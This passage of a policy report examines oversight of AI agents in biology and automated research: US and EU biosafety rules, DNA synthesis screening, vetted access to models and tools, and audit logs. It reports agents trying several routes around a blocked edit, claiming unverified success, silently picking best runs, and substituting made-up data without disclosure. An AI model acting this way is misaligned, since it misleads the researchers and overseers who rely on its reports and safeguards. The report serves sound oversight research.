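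Computational projects may still involve paperwork. The U.S. government includes bioinformatics in its definition of life sciences research, and institutions have to confirm that someone has evaluated every life sciences proposal seeking federal funding. A project that only designs proteins on a computer therefore seems to need a written statement, even though the policy allows the work. Agency guidance could settle this.

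The White House science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban on funding biology that uses AI. The policy gives the group no power to approve or stop a project, even a dangerous one.

The NIH draft mentions AI only in its definition of a "novel agent", which includes as an example an organism made using synthetic biology and AI. Such an organism would go to NIH first if it had no established containment level. The draft covers laboratory work, so it would not apply while the design exists only on a computer. Once physical work begins, the need for approval depends on the biohazard, so the same work would need the same approval whether a student or a robot controlled by an AI agent did it.

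The rules about staff are harder to apply. Under the draft, lead researchers train and supervise their laboratory workers, and the committee assesses those workers' expertise. The July policy requires researchers to name key personnel and tell the funder when they change, but it defines them as individuals. A laboratory could probably replace the model behind its agent mid-project without breaking either rule.

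A committee could still ask about the agent, since it reviews a laboratory's procedures and practices, but it might not know what to ask because neither text requires a member who understands AI agents. Institutions can fix this without waiting for federal action. They could add a line to the protocol form for the agent, its model version and its permissions, treat any change to that line as an amendment, and invite a software expert to the meeting.

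### Parts that agent systems can borrow

Laboratory software could copy much of this machinery even where no committee has authority.

Tiered review is the easiest part to copy. In the NIH draft, a member who reviews a project alone can refer it to the full committee. The committee also learns of every approval a member gives alone and records it in the minutes, so it can notice if a member is too lenient. A program could sort protocols into tiers in the same way and send the committee a list of those it placed in the lowest tier. For research the draft covers, however, a committee member would still have to give the approval.

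Researchers would need an approved protocol amendment before making any change that could affect the original safety assessment, though one reviewer could handle minor changes. Software can enforce this by comparing each new request with the approved plan. The same check would have caught the unlogged budget change in Toronto.

Ethics rules make one exception, which lets a researcher change an approved study without asking first if the change is necessary to protect participants from an immediate hazard. The researcher then explains the change to the board afterwards. An agent could have similar freedom to lower a temperature or a dose without asking, but not to raise it. However, the safe direction is not always obvious. Switching off the field in the Duke experiment would have lost all the ions, and stopping a stirrer can make a reaction overheat. The approved plan should therefore list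 the emergency actions that the agent may take.

Continuing review fits agents less well because it is scheduled by date. The NIH draft would limit each approval to three years. The Toronto agent submitted about 1.5 wells an hour during its long unattended stretch, and an agent working at that rate without a break would submit about 40,000 wells in three years. Laboratories could instead schedule a review after a set number of experiments, or whenever the agent starts on a new goal.

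Incident reports should also cover failures that a backup catches. The NIH draft would require notice within 24 hours, and a full report within 30 days, for events such as a possible laboratory infection or a release that could endanger the community. At the two highest biosafety levels, a laboratory would have to report certain equipment failures even if the backup worked. The same rule makes sense for software. If the first check lets a forbidden request through, that failure should be reported even if a second check stops the request.

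Most of the warning signs described so far would not count as biosafety incidents. For example, no one was near a pathogen when the Lightfall agent tried three ways to make a blocked edit. The draft also provides for a national centre that would collect confidential reports of near misses. NIH could not use those reports to punish an institution unless the event caused an infection or a release into the environment. Agents could make such reporting far easier, because the software already logs every refused request. GovAI's registry would extend this reporting to AI-assisted work, and with a common format, laboratories could learn from each other's failures.

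Suspension is the strongest power committees have, and it is difficult to automate well. A stop order has to reach the agent, the jobs it has already queued and any other agent working on the same project. Living cultures keep growing after the software stops, so someone also has to decide beforehand how to leave the experiment safe.

Rules for pausing work should also explain how it can resume. In June 2025, NIH announced that it would end support for gain-of-function projects that met the government's definition of dangerous (NIH, 2025). Projects that might meet that definition were still on hold in September 2026 because NIH had not yet written the rules for reviewing them. A laboratory that pauses an agent should say who can restart it and what evidence they need, or its staff will hesitate to pause it.

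### The European Union's approach

European rules on laboratory biology apply regardless of who funds the work. Directive 2009/41/EC, which covers genetically modified microorganisms in contained settings, applies to anyone responsible for the work, including companies. It divides activities into four risk classes. A laboratory must notify a national authority before it first uses its premises for such work, and it needs the authority's consent for the two highest classes. It must report accidents immediately. The authority can order changes to the work, suspend it or end it.

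The directive applies to an experiment whether a person or an agent runs it. It covers only genetically modified microbes, though separate worker-safety rules cover natural pathogens. Like the American policies, it does not apply while a design exists only on a computer.

The EU AI Act may not cover the agent itself, because Article 2 contains two exemptions for research. The first covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development on AI before a product reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

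If a university builds an agent for its own chemistry laboratory and uses it only there, the agent is probably exempt from the EU AI Act. A general agent that a company sells to banks, law firms and laboratories is not exempt, because research is not its sole purpose. But the Act's strictest rules would rarely apply to laboratory work, because they cover safety parts in certain regulated products and a list of uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, that does not include scientific research.

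The company that supplies the general-purpose model behind an agent still has duties under the Act, so a university could have an exempt agent running on a regulated model. For the most capable models, these duties include assessing and reducing serious risks to the public. In October 2026, GovAI published recommendations on how developers should handle biological risks under these rules.

The exemptions are defensible, since a student who builds an experimental agent should not need the paperwork of a medical device maker. But they leave it to other rules to protect the public from the research itself. Those rules largely do so for modified microbes in Europe, but much less for a chemistry agent that proposes a toxic compound or an agent that designs a virus without making it.

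### Laboratories outside the funding system

The main objection to relying on committees is that they often have authority only over funded institutions, named materials or human participants. This is largely true in the United States. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that US oversight relies mainly on federal funding, leaving gaps in regulation and visibility where that funding is absent.

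According to the Congressional Research Service, no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity has enforceable penalties beyond the Select Agent Program, which covers only certain dangerous organisms and toxins. The program's penalties apply to everyone, but an AI agent could design something that is not on its list. The July policy's definition is broad enough to cover new organisms, but the policy's authority comes from grants.

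The table below applies the rules to a hypothetical experiment in which a laboratory modifies a virus in a way that might help it spread. The virus is not on the Select Agent list.

| Who does the work | July 2026 policy | NIH draft, if adopted | EU directive, if the laboratory were in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university with a federal grant for the project | Independent review before funding | Committee approval | Notification or consent, depending on class |
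| The same university, with a company paying | The university evaluates the project and reports it annually | Committee approval, if the university takes any NIH money | The same |
| A start-up with no federal money | Encouraged to follow similar procedures | Voluntary | The same |
| The start-up's agent, working only on a computer | Not prohibited, unless an entity of concern is involved | Not covered | Not covered |

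Start-ups without federal funding are the biggest gap. The U.S. government warns that ignoring the policy could hurt a company's chances of getting federal money later, but this won't worry a company that never plans to apply. According to the policy itself, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research requires new legislation. A working group will explore options for privately funded work.

Congress could also reach private laboratories through their suppliers. A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy again leaves out private laboratories, companies and individuals. NTI wants Congress to combine two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that covers every supplier,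 whoever the customer is. If the bills don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

A supplier rule has the advantage that the government doesn't have to find every small laboratory. It would cover the start-up in the table if the start-up ordered DNA for the virus, but not a laboratory that works with natural samples or stocks it already has. The check is also limited to the order, which may reveal little about the project, and the rule doesn't cover a chemistry agent or a company that experiments on its own customers. Privately funded research on people generally falls outside the Common Rule, although private trials of drugs and medical devices still need ethics board review under separate Food and Drug Administration rules.

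GovAI's proposals would extend oversight further in some ways. Start-ups usually need investors and insurance, so investors or insurers could require proof of a working biosafety programme. A hobbyist may have neither, but could still be covered if access to powerful biology tools required a biosafety certificate. That requirement would not cover someone who has already downloaded a model.

The European approach covers private laboratories most directly. A similar American law could require every laboratory to notify an authority before doing certain kinds of work, regardless of who funds it. The law would need inspectors and a clear definition of the work covered, since too broad a definition would subject thousands of harmless projects to the requirement. The three tiers in the NIH draft would be a reasonable starting point, because the lightest could require only a short form.

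Even such a law would cover only the physical work. To review what an agent designs before anyone makes it, a government would have to regulate computational research, which the July policy deliberately does not cover.

| Framework | Unit reviewed | Usable part for agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics boards | A study on people or their identifiable data | Single-reviewer approval, emergency changes, suspension | Misuse of results; most private research outside medical products |
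| Animal-care committees | A protocol using live vertebrates | Approved ranges, regular inspections | Many mice and rats in private laboratories |
| Biosafety committees under the NIH draft | A project with a biohazard | Three tiers, amendments, incident and near-miss reports | Institutions without NIH money; computational design |
| July 2026 US policy | A proposal, then the research as it proceeds | Duty to stop, 24-hour notice, yearly checks | Private laboratories; most computational work |
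| EU directive on modified microbes | Premises and a class of activity | Notification regardless of funding | Chemistry, data and computational design |
| EU AI Act | An AI system or model | Duties on suppliers of general-purpose models | Agents developed solely for research |
| GovAI's biosafety agenda | A laboratory, its tools and its incidents | Stop conditions, a shared registry, checks by insurers | A proposal with no legal force |
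| Jimenez and colleagues' reforms | An agent and each physical experiment it starts | Evaluation before use, authorisation on record | No settled definition of one experiment |

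## Vetted access to tools, materials and automated laboratories

A start-up that takes no public money may never deal with a biosafety committee, but it still has to get its DNA, software and equipment from suppliers. Vetted access relies on those suppliers to check the customer, whether a scientist or an AI agent placed the order.

Supporters want these checks applied to specialised biological tools, synthetic DNA, cloud laboratories and the strongest AI models, because these are the few points where a plan becomes something people can use. An agent can write a hundred protocols in a day, far more than anyone could review, but most will never be carried out, and carrying one out usually requires a supplier.

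### The argument for governing execution

*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that debates about AI and biological weapons often confuse giving someone information with carrying out scientific work. Today's agents are increasingly good at long-range planning, coordinating structured tasks and working with robots or other software, but they still struggle with hands-on laboratory skills, ambiguous physical results and open-ended troubleshooting.

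Agents therefore help some people much more than others. A novice working at home with a chatbot still lacks the manual skills, while a well-funded group with an automated laboratory can have machines do much of the handling. The paper's main concerns are well-funded non-state groups and some kinds of attack on agriculture. It recommends governing the "execution layer" through stronger DNA screening, improving disease surveillance and investing more in AI-assisted defences.

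This is a good argument for checking customers at automated laboratories, where an agent's strengths count most, but it depends on agents' current weaknesses. If agents become good at troubleshooting from photographs and instrument readings, novices will gain more from them, and the agents' advice will matter more than the paper suggests.

The American research organisation RAND also proposes earlier checks, on access to data. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, says most of the dangerous thresholds in AI biology have not yet been crossed. She is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities, because companies already keep much of their biological data private. RAND supports the continued production of large datasets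 for medicine but would give only legitimate scientists access to those most open to misuse. This resembles the biosecurity data levels.

The case for tiered access to data is strongest for unpublished data, because nobody can recall a dataset once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a DNA supplier can still refuse future orders.

### How well agents operate biological tools

Specialised biological tools usually take expertise to run, which has limited who could misuse them. In a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents reduce the expertise needed. They cite an index of more than 1,100 such tools released since 2019.

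The team first asked agents based on seven leading language models to choose a suitable tool. When the question only named a function, such as designing a protein, many models scored at or near 80%, in both multiple-choice and open answers. Every model did worse when the question described a design problem within a larger workflow. Refusals explain part of the drop, but the models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse.

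The agents then tried simple tasks with EVEscape, which predicts how viral variants might evade immunity, and ESM3, a protein-design model. They could operate both, but most could not do so consistently. Their failures often came from mistakes in handling data or working without help. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably improve the results, so even an expert might struggle to predict which instructions would help.

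Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may make these tools easier for non-experts to use. The evidence supports that modest claim, but the tasks covered only the first steps of using a tool and did not test whether an agent could design anything dangerous. The companies' refusals and filters also blocked many of the riskier questions, so the scores partly reflect what the companies allow. The study came out in June 2026, and newer models are probably more reliable.

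If the need for expertise no longer limits who can use a tool, its developer could vet users instead. Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* that safeguards built into the tools are ineffective against today's agents. Even keeping a tool private may offer limited protection. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people get around safeguards by modifying biological AI tools or building their own.

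Both findings weaken the case for relying on tool-level checks and strengthen the case for checks on physical materials, since an agent can write its own software but cannot produce physical DNA just by writing code.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA online. A supplier can deliver short pieces within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces in about a week. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), based on workshops with suppliers, researchers and officials, describes how screening should work:

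1. The customer gives a name, institution, address, phone number and email. The supplier verifies the customer's identity for every order, mostly with automated checks, such as whether the shipping address matches the institution.
2. The customer states whether the order includes a "sequence of concern", meaning one that could contribute to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.
3. Software compares the order with a database of such sequences.
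4. If the software or the customer flags the order, the supplier checks that the customer and institution are legitimate and have a safe and peaceful purpose.
5. If the supplier cannot confirm this, it declines the order. It also reports illegitimate orders and keeps records.

Most customers go through only the first three steps. A yeast laboratory that orders an ordinary yeast gene should not have to explain its research.

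Comparing a sequence with the database is an imprecise way to identify hazards. Under the 2024 American framework that EBRC was explaining, a sequence was of concern if its closest match came from a federally regulated organism or toxin. But many sequences found only in regulated organisms are harmless, and some hazardous ones come from unregulated sources. AI design tools may also produce sequences that work like a known hazard without closely resembling it. EBRC would prefer to screen for what a sequence does, but acknowledges that this is hard to standardise.

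An agent with a purchasing account can complete the first step as easily as a person, because the supplier verifies the account holder. The UK Biobank case, in which people used registered colleagues' accounts, suggests that this check isn't enough for sensitive orders. A supplier could accept routine orders from an agent but require a named person to confirm any order that the software flags.

EBRC also suggests certificates that would let trusted customers order certain sequences of concern without a new check each time. Like researcher passports, these would save time, but letting an agent use them would be risky unless they also specified the project and the quantity.

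### The new American policy

The White House policy of 5 November 2026 replaces the 2024 framework, under which suppliers declared their own compliance. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set screening standards and verify the services that screen orders. The health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers.

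Approved suppliers will have to send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, to a verified screening service. The first stage of the 2024 framework set the minimum at 200, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers will also have to verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

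Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, could otherwise let users bypass the suppliers. NTI considers the policy's handling of these machines one of its strengths, because they will have to block any job that a verified service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. This enforcement works regardless of what the agent's own software permits.

The penalties resemble those in the July policy on high-risk biology, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities will therefore have good reason to control which suppliers their AI agents can order from.

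*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, collects experts' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts whether NIST will get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy, but thinks the minimum DNA length leaves a gap and that suppliers could miss a dangerous purchase if the customer splits it among them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. The rules cover only new benchtop DNA synthesizers. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or replace those already in laboratories, but don't have to.

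The private research that the policy leaves out accounts for an estimated 25% of American work on human pathogens. Suppliers with both public and private customers may screen everyone, since running two systems is awkward, but the policy doesn't require it. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), life scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening.

### Screening rules in other countries

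Voluntary British guidance, published in October 2024, recommends much the same checks. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, suppliers should ask customers to update their details every 18 months, and some sequences require proof that the customer may legally have them.

The European Commission proposed mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) expect the European Union to adopt the proposal in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. It would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, including those with only private customers.

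*Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) cites RAND Europe's estimate that mandatory EU screening would bring €4.6 billion a year in benefits, or about €6 in avoided losses for every €1 spent. Voluntary measures would bring only €193 million. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about rare disasters, so the comparison between the two options is more useful than the totals.

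An international standard for screening has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country is obliged to adopt it. China has no national screening policy, although major suppliers there, including BGI, have joined the industry's voluntary scheme. American rules may also affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that making screening a condition of access to that market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. This would require a law that also covers private buyers, and foreign suppliers would have to apply the same checks to their other customers.

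### What cloud laboratories can check

A cloud laboratory is better placed than a DNA supplier to judge a request. It could verify the customer's identity, check the materials it handles against a hazard list and use the instructions sent to its machines to review the whole protocol, which a DNA supplier never sees.

These checks appear to have no common standard, so each company decides what to screen. The November policy regulates purchases of DNA and synthesisers, but not the choice of experiments. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose risk-tiered biosafety rules that would cover cloud laboratories, but their proposal is only a recommendation.

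Remote customers also complicate DNA screening. If a cloud laboratory orders DNA for a client's experiment, the supplier may check only the laboratory, which will look like an established, legitimate buyer. Earlier American guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, recommends verifying everyone who receives a sequence of concern and recording each transfer, but a remote client may receive only the results. The simplest solution would be for the laboratory to give the supplier the client's name and purpose with any flagged order.

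The laboratory also needs to know whether its client is using an agent. A client who passed the identity check in January might connect an agent in March and submit ten times as many experiments. The original check would still identify the client correctly but reveal little about how the account is now used. Cloud laboratories could require customers to declare agents and set campaign limits for them, as the Toronto researchers did.

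### Vetted access to the strongest AI models

AI companies restrict some biology work in their general products, and these restrictions also affect legitimate scientists. In the RAND test, closed models often refused tasks involving viral proteins, which vaccine researchers study every day. Vetted-access programmes are meant to give these scientists access without lifting the restrictions for everyone.

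Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. According to Owens, the company did not at the time offer protein design and some other biology capabilities for general use in its most capable model.

OpenAI introduced a special-access programme for life scientists with GPT-5 in August 2025. It offered a less restricted version of the model to vetted organisations working in areas such as biodefence. OpenAI considered each applicant's biosafety and security controls and its planned use of the model. A university laboratory with a biosafety officer could probably provide this information easily, while an independent scientist might have little to show.

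Approving an organisation is only the first step, because its staff and agents may then use the model thousands of times. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, suggests extra authorisation, logging and human review for higher-risk work. It also recommends monitoring agents differently from chatbots, because signs of misuse may be spread across tool calls, code and data access rather than appearing in a single prompt.

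These programmes don't cover models that anyone can download and modify.

### Which checks are mandatory in December 2026

Most of these checks are still voluntary or are part of rules that have not fully taken effect. The new American DNA policy will be phased in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. A California law on gene synthesis at the state's public universities is already in effect.

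| Checkpoint | What the supplier or authority checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA, United States | Customer and sequence | Mandatory in stages for federally funded life sciences, fully from October 2027 |
| New benchtop synthesisers, United States | Buyer and each job | Same timetable |
| Synthetic DNA, United Kingdom | Customer and sequence | Voluntary guidance |
| Synthetic DNA, European Union | Customer and sequence | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 |
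| Cloud laboratories | Customer, materials and protocol | Apparently no dedicated rules |
| Specialised biological tools | User and purpose | Mostly the developer's choice |
| Strongest AI models | Organisation, safeguards and planned use | Mostly the company's choice |
| Exports of listed biological materials | Item, destination and recipient | Mandatory |

### What export controls add

Export controls require a licence to send certain materials, equipment and technical information abroad. They apply to private companies as well as universities, so they cover some laboratories that funding rules miss. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes them, together with controls on DNA synthesis, as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful biological agents from scratch. It also warns that authorities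 lack the capacity to enforce them.

Sometimes a country controls exports more tightly than use at home. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* gives the example of Singapore, where the export law covers listed synthetic DNA but the law on domestic use and transfer names only natural pathogens. A laboratory there could need a licence to send such DNA abroad but not to give it to another laboratory in Singapore.

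Export controls also rely on lists, so like the Select Agent Program they can miss a dangerous sequence that an agent has newly designed.

Export controls largely exempt open research. American rules generally do not apply to published information and software, or to the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. European rules make similar exceptions for basic research and information in the public domain. These exemptions cover knowledge, so a university may still need a licence to ship a listed material. They are sensible, because science would slow badly if every paper needed a licence. But an agent can read everything the exemptions leave open, so the controls are mainly effective at restricting physical goods.

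### Whether imperfect checks help

The usual argument for vetting is that a person planning harm has to get past several checks, so each one can be imperfect. On this view, vetting is still useful even if agents can get past the barriers in biological tools and suppliers miss some orders. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) organises possible measures by the steps needed to create a biological threat. Guerra also wants a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches".

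The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose an AI company stops 50% of harmful attempts, a tool developer 30% and a DNA supplier 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that gets through all three is:

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.07

The DNA check alone would let through 20% of attempts, so adding the other two checks cuts successful attempts by almost two-thirds. If the tool check stopped nothing, as the RAND finding suggests it might, 10% would get through. The tool check would then only inconvenience honest users, though the other layers would still be worth having.

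The calculation fails if the checks share a weakness. All three suppliers might accept the same stolen university login, and then the extra layers would add little protection. The suppliers would therefore do better to check different things, such as the account, the sequence and the purpose of the experiment.

Repeated attempts also weaken screening. If a supplier catches a bad order 80% of the time and a customer tries five suppliers with equally effective, independent checks, the chance that all five catch it is only about 33%. An agent can make such repeated attempts with little effort. The November policy's requirement to report flagged orders to federal authorities is therefore as important as the refusals, since a customer can simply try again after an unreported refusal.

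The Frontier Model Forum supports this layered approach and names DNA screening as one of the checkpoints outside AI companies' products. Its members have an obvious interest in sharing the burden with other industries, but the argument does not depend on their support, since the position paper and RAND reach similar conclusions.

### Who passes the check

The main objection to vetting is that it favours established institutions. A supplier can quickly confirm that a professor works at a large university with a biosafety office. A community laboratory, a two-person company or a scientist at a little-known institute abroad may be just as legitimate but have much more trouble proving it. EBRC acknowledges that the evidence customers provide varies greatly in quality and detail.

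Suppliers face a similar problem. Mehta and Hopkins warn that badly designed rules could protect large DNA companies from smaller competitors, which can less easily afford to comply.

Affiliation with an established institution is also an imperfect sign of good intentions. The listings of UK Biobank data were linked to approved research projects. If the position paper is right that well-funded groups are the greater concern, a check based on a company name, a business address and a safety officer could let through the people it is meant to stop while turning away a harmless hobbyist. Suppliers should give more weight to evidence about the order itself, such as an approved protocol or confirmation from someone who knows the project.

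Some of the unfairness is avoidable. Small suppliers can use free, open-source screening software from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation. Peresson and Stadler want financial help for small companies and public laboratories, and a standard procedure that lets suppliers ask for more information about a flagged order before refusing it. Independent services could also verify scientists without a large institution behind them.

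*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and genetic material to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get. The last target has no number, which makes it the easiest to neglect. Suppliers could make it measurable by publishing how often they refuse or delay legitimate orders, with separate figures for universities, small companies and independent scientists.

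## Records and responsibility after the fact

Vetting and advance approval slow every researcher, including the great majority who mean no harm. Supporters of audit records would let more work go ahead if others can check it afterwards.

In a survey published in August 2026, Ding and colleagues treat safety and integrity problems as failures of auditability, because harm becomes possible where nobody can independently check what an agent did or claimed. They list common faults with the minimum evidence needed to start exposing each one. For a result picked from many attempts, this is the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them. For undisclosed human help, it is a record of where people stepped in at each stage.

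Many faults in automated research arise only after a committee has reviewed the plan. The committee cannot tell from a proposal whether the agent will run an analysis 20 times and report only the best result. Records can reveal this later, and they take little effort to keep because software writes them while the agent works. An auditor can read a sample of them without holding up the rest of the work.

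The survey by Ding and colleagues covers computing research, where scientists can usually withdraw a wrong result, and they do not present it as a complete account of safety. For dual-use risk, they ask for a safety review as evidence. Such a review is most useful before the dangerous step, so even on their account some checks have to happen beforehand.

### What a useful record contains

A good record lets someone who was not there reconstruct the study without trusting the agent. The entries below are invented examples for an agent that searches hospital records for a link between a drug and melanoma.

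| Item | Example entry | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Test whether the drug lowers melanoma risk" | Whether the agent answered the question it received |
| Data version | Extract 12, with the number of patients | Whether the agent dropped patients or used other data |
| Model version | Model, instructions and random seed | Whether a new model explains a new result |
| Tool calls | 41 analyses with code and output, six of them failed | How many attempts lie behind the reported result |
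| Refusals | Request for postcodes blocked | Whether the agent then tried another route |
| Approvals | Lead researcher approved version 3 of the plan | Whether the agent ran the approved version |
| Changes to limits | Maximum raised from 30 analyses to 50, with a name and a reason | Who widened the permission |
| Responsible person | Lead researcher, with a deputy | Who has to answer questions |

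Records of failed attempts matter as much as records of successful ones. *RIDAR* (2026), a system for detecting integrity problems in agents' research, keeps a ledger of the goal, the explicit limits and the results, including unsuccessful and unfinished runs. *ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026) proposes a minimum standard for recording how agents choose experiments. But recording a choice does not show that it was good. Even with pilot runs to compare the options, Guo's better method could certify only 48.1% of decisions as close to the best available.

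The agent must not be able to edit the record. One common protection is a hash, a short code that software computes from a piece of text and that changes if the text changes. Each entry's hash can include the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *H* is the hash function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. If someone deletes a refusal from the middle of the log, the later hashes no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so an outside body, such as the data holder or the funder, should keep a copy of the latest hash.

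A full log may also contain protected data, because it stores what each tool returned. In the melanoma study, the log would have to stay in the same secure environment as the patients' records.

### Why the agent's own summary is not enough

Agents usually finish with a summary of what they did, which is much easier to read than a log but can be wrong. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none passed verification. Claimed and verified success matched only when the system itself required verification.

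*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a subtler case from a test called InnovationEval. Agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Without the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

A reviewer can also use the log to tell different faults apart. *RIDAR* counts a claim as misreporting if the log contradicts it, and as fabrication if the log contains no trace of the work. If the log neither supports nor contradicts the claim, the agent has overstated its result. These distinctions depend on a complete log, since a missing entry would make honest work look like fabrication.

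*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a review of the raw model calls and all the code that agents committed in two projects. The reviewers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents had dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results. The reviewers could reach this conclusion because they had these records as well as the finished papers.

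### Four failures that a paper can hide

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much logs and code help. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a machine-learning study from an idea to a finished paper. Most published tasks already appear in language models' training data, so the team invented a new one. The systems had to develop programs that learn a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes. The team tested for four failures separately.

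**Choosing easy datasets.** Each system had to pick four datasets from a list of 20. The names were random codes, the order changed each time, and the list gave the best known score for each dataset, which was higher for easier ones. Agent Laboratory took the first four in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, which is careless but does not favour easy data because the order varied. The AI Scientist v2 took 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when the list omitted the scores.

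To check whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 trained on test data, researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the answers. Neither system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs, after replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs. Agent Laboratory's papers did not disclose the substitutions, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't either.

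Luo and colleagues tested whether two AI research systems would selectively report a flattering measure of accuracy. They defined two equally valid measures, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours, then altered the test labels so that one measure looked worse. Agent Laboratory followed the order of the instructions. When they listed the shape measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the flattering one. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead. The researchers found no deliberate misuse in either system.

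Picking the best result afterwards can make a method look better than it is. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods that all guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each should score about 50%, but the best of the 20 will typically score about 53%. Researchers avoid this error by choosing a method on other data and using the test data once, at the end.

To test whether the systems used test scores to choose between versions of a project, the team gave each system five versions, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. The team then reversed only the test scores. A system that ignored those scores would have kept choosing the same version. Agent Laboratory chose the originally best version 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the originally worst version before the reversal, but chose it 49.0% of the time afterward.

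This last failure is the most serious, because the paper can mislead by leaving out the other attempts, even if it describes the chosen experiment accurately.

### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 projects for each failure, half of them with the fault, and asked a language model reviewer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find it. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Failure | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with paper, logs and code |
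|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test answers | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Flattering measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Best result picked afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for research that AI systems carry out autonomously. Their results justify this. A model checking such research for faults did about as well as guessing when it had only the paper, and better when it also had the logs and code. The size of the improvement is uncertain. The systems rarely or never leaked test answers or misused measures on their own, so the team inserted those faults by hand. For leaked answers, it also edited the logs to match, which guaranteed that they would contain evidence of the fault. The published comparison doesn't separate logs from code, so it is unclear which helped more.

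False alarms would also be a problem. With the full record, the model caught 78.3% of the faulty projects but flagged 30.0% of the sound ones. If one paper in ten had a fault, the model would flag about 78 faulty papers and 270 sound ones in every 1,000. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would be faulty, so a journal could use the model to decide which papers people should check, but not which to reject.

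Nobody appears to have repeated these four tests on current systems. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, object that Luo and colleagues tested only early systems without modern coding agents. The objection is fair, and the exact failure rates are probably out of date. But InnovationEval suggests that newer agents still tend to pick the best result.

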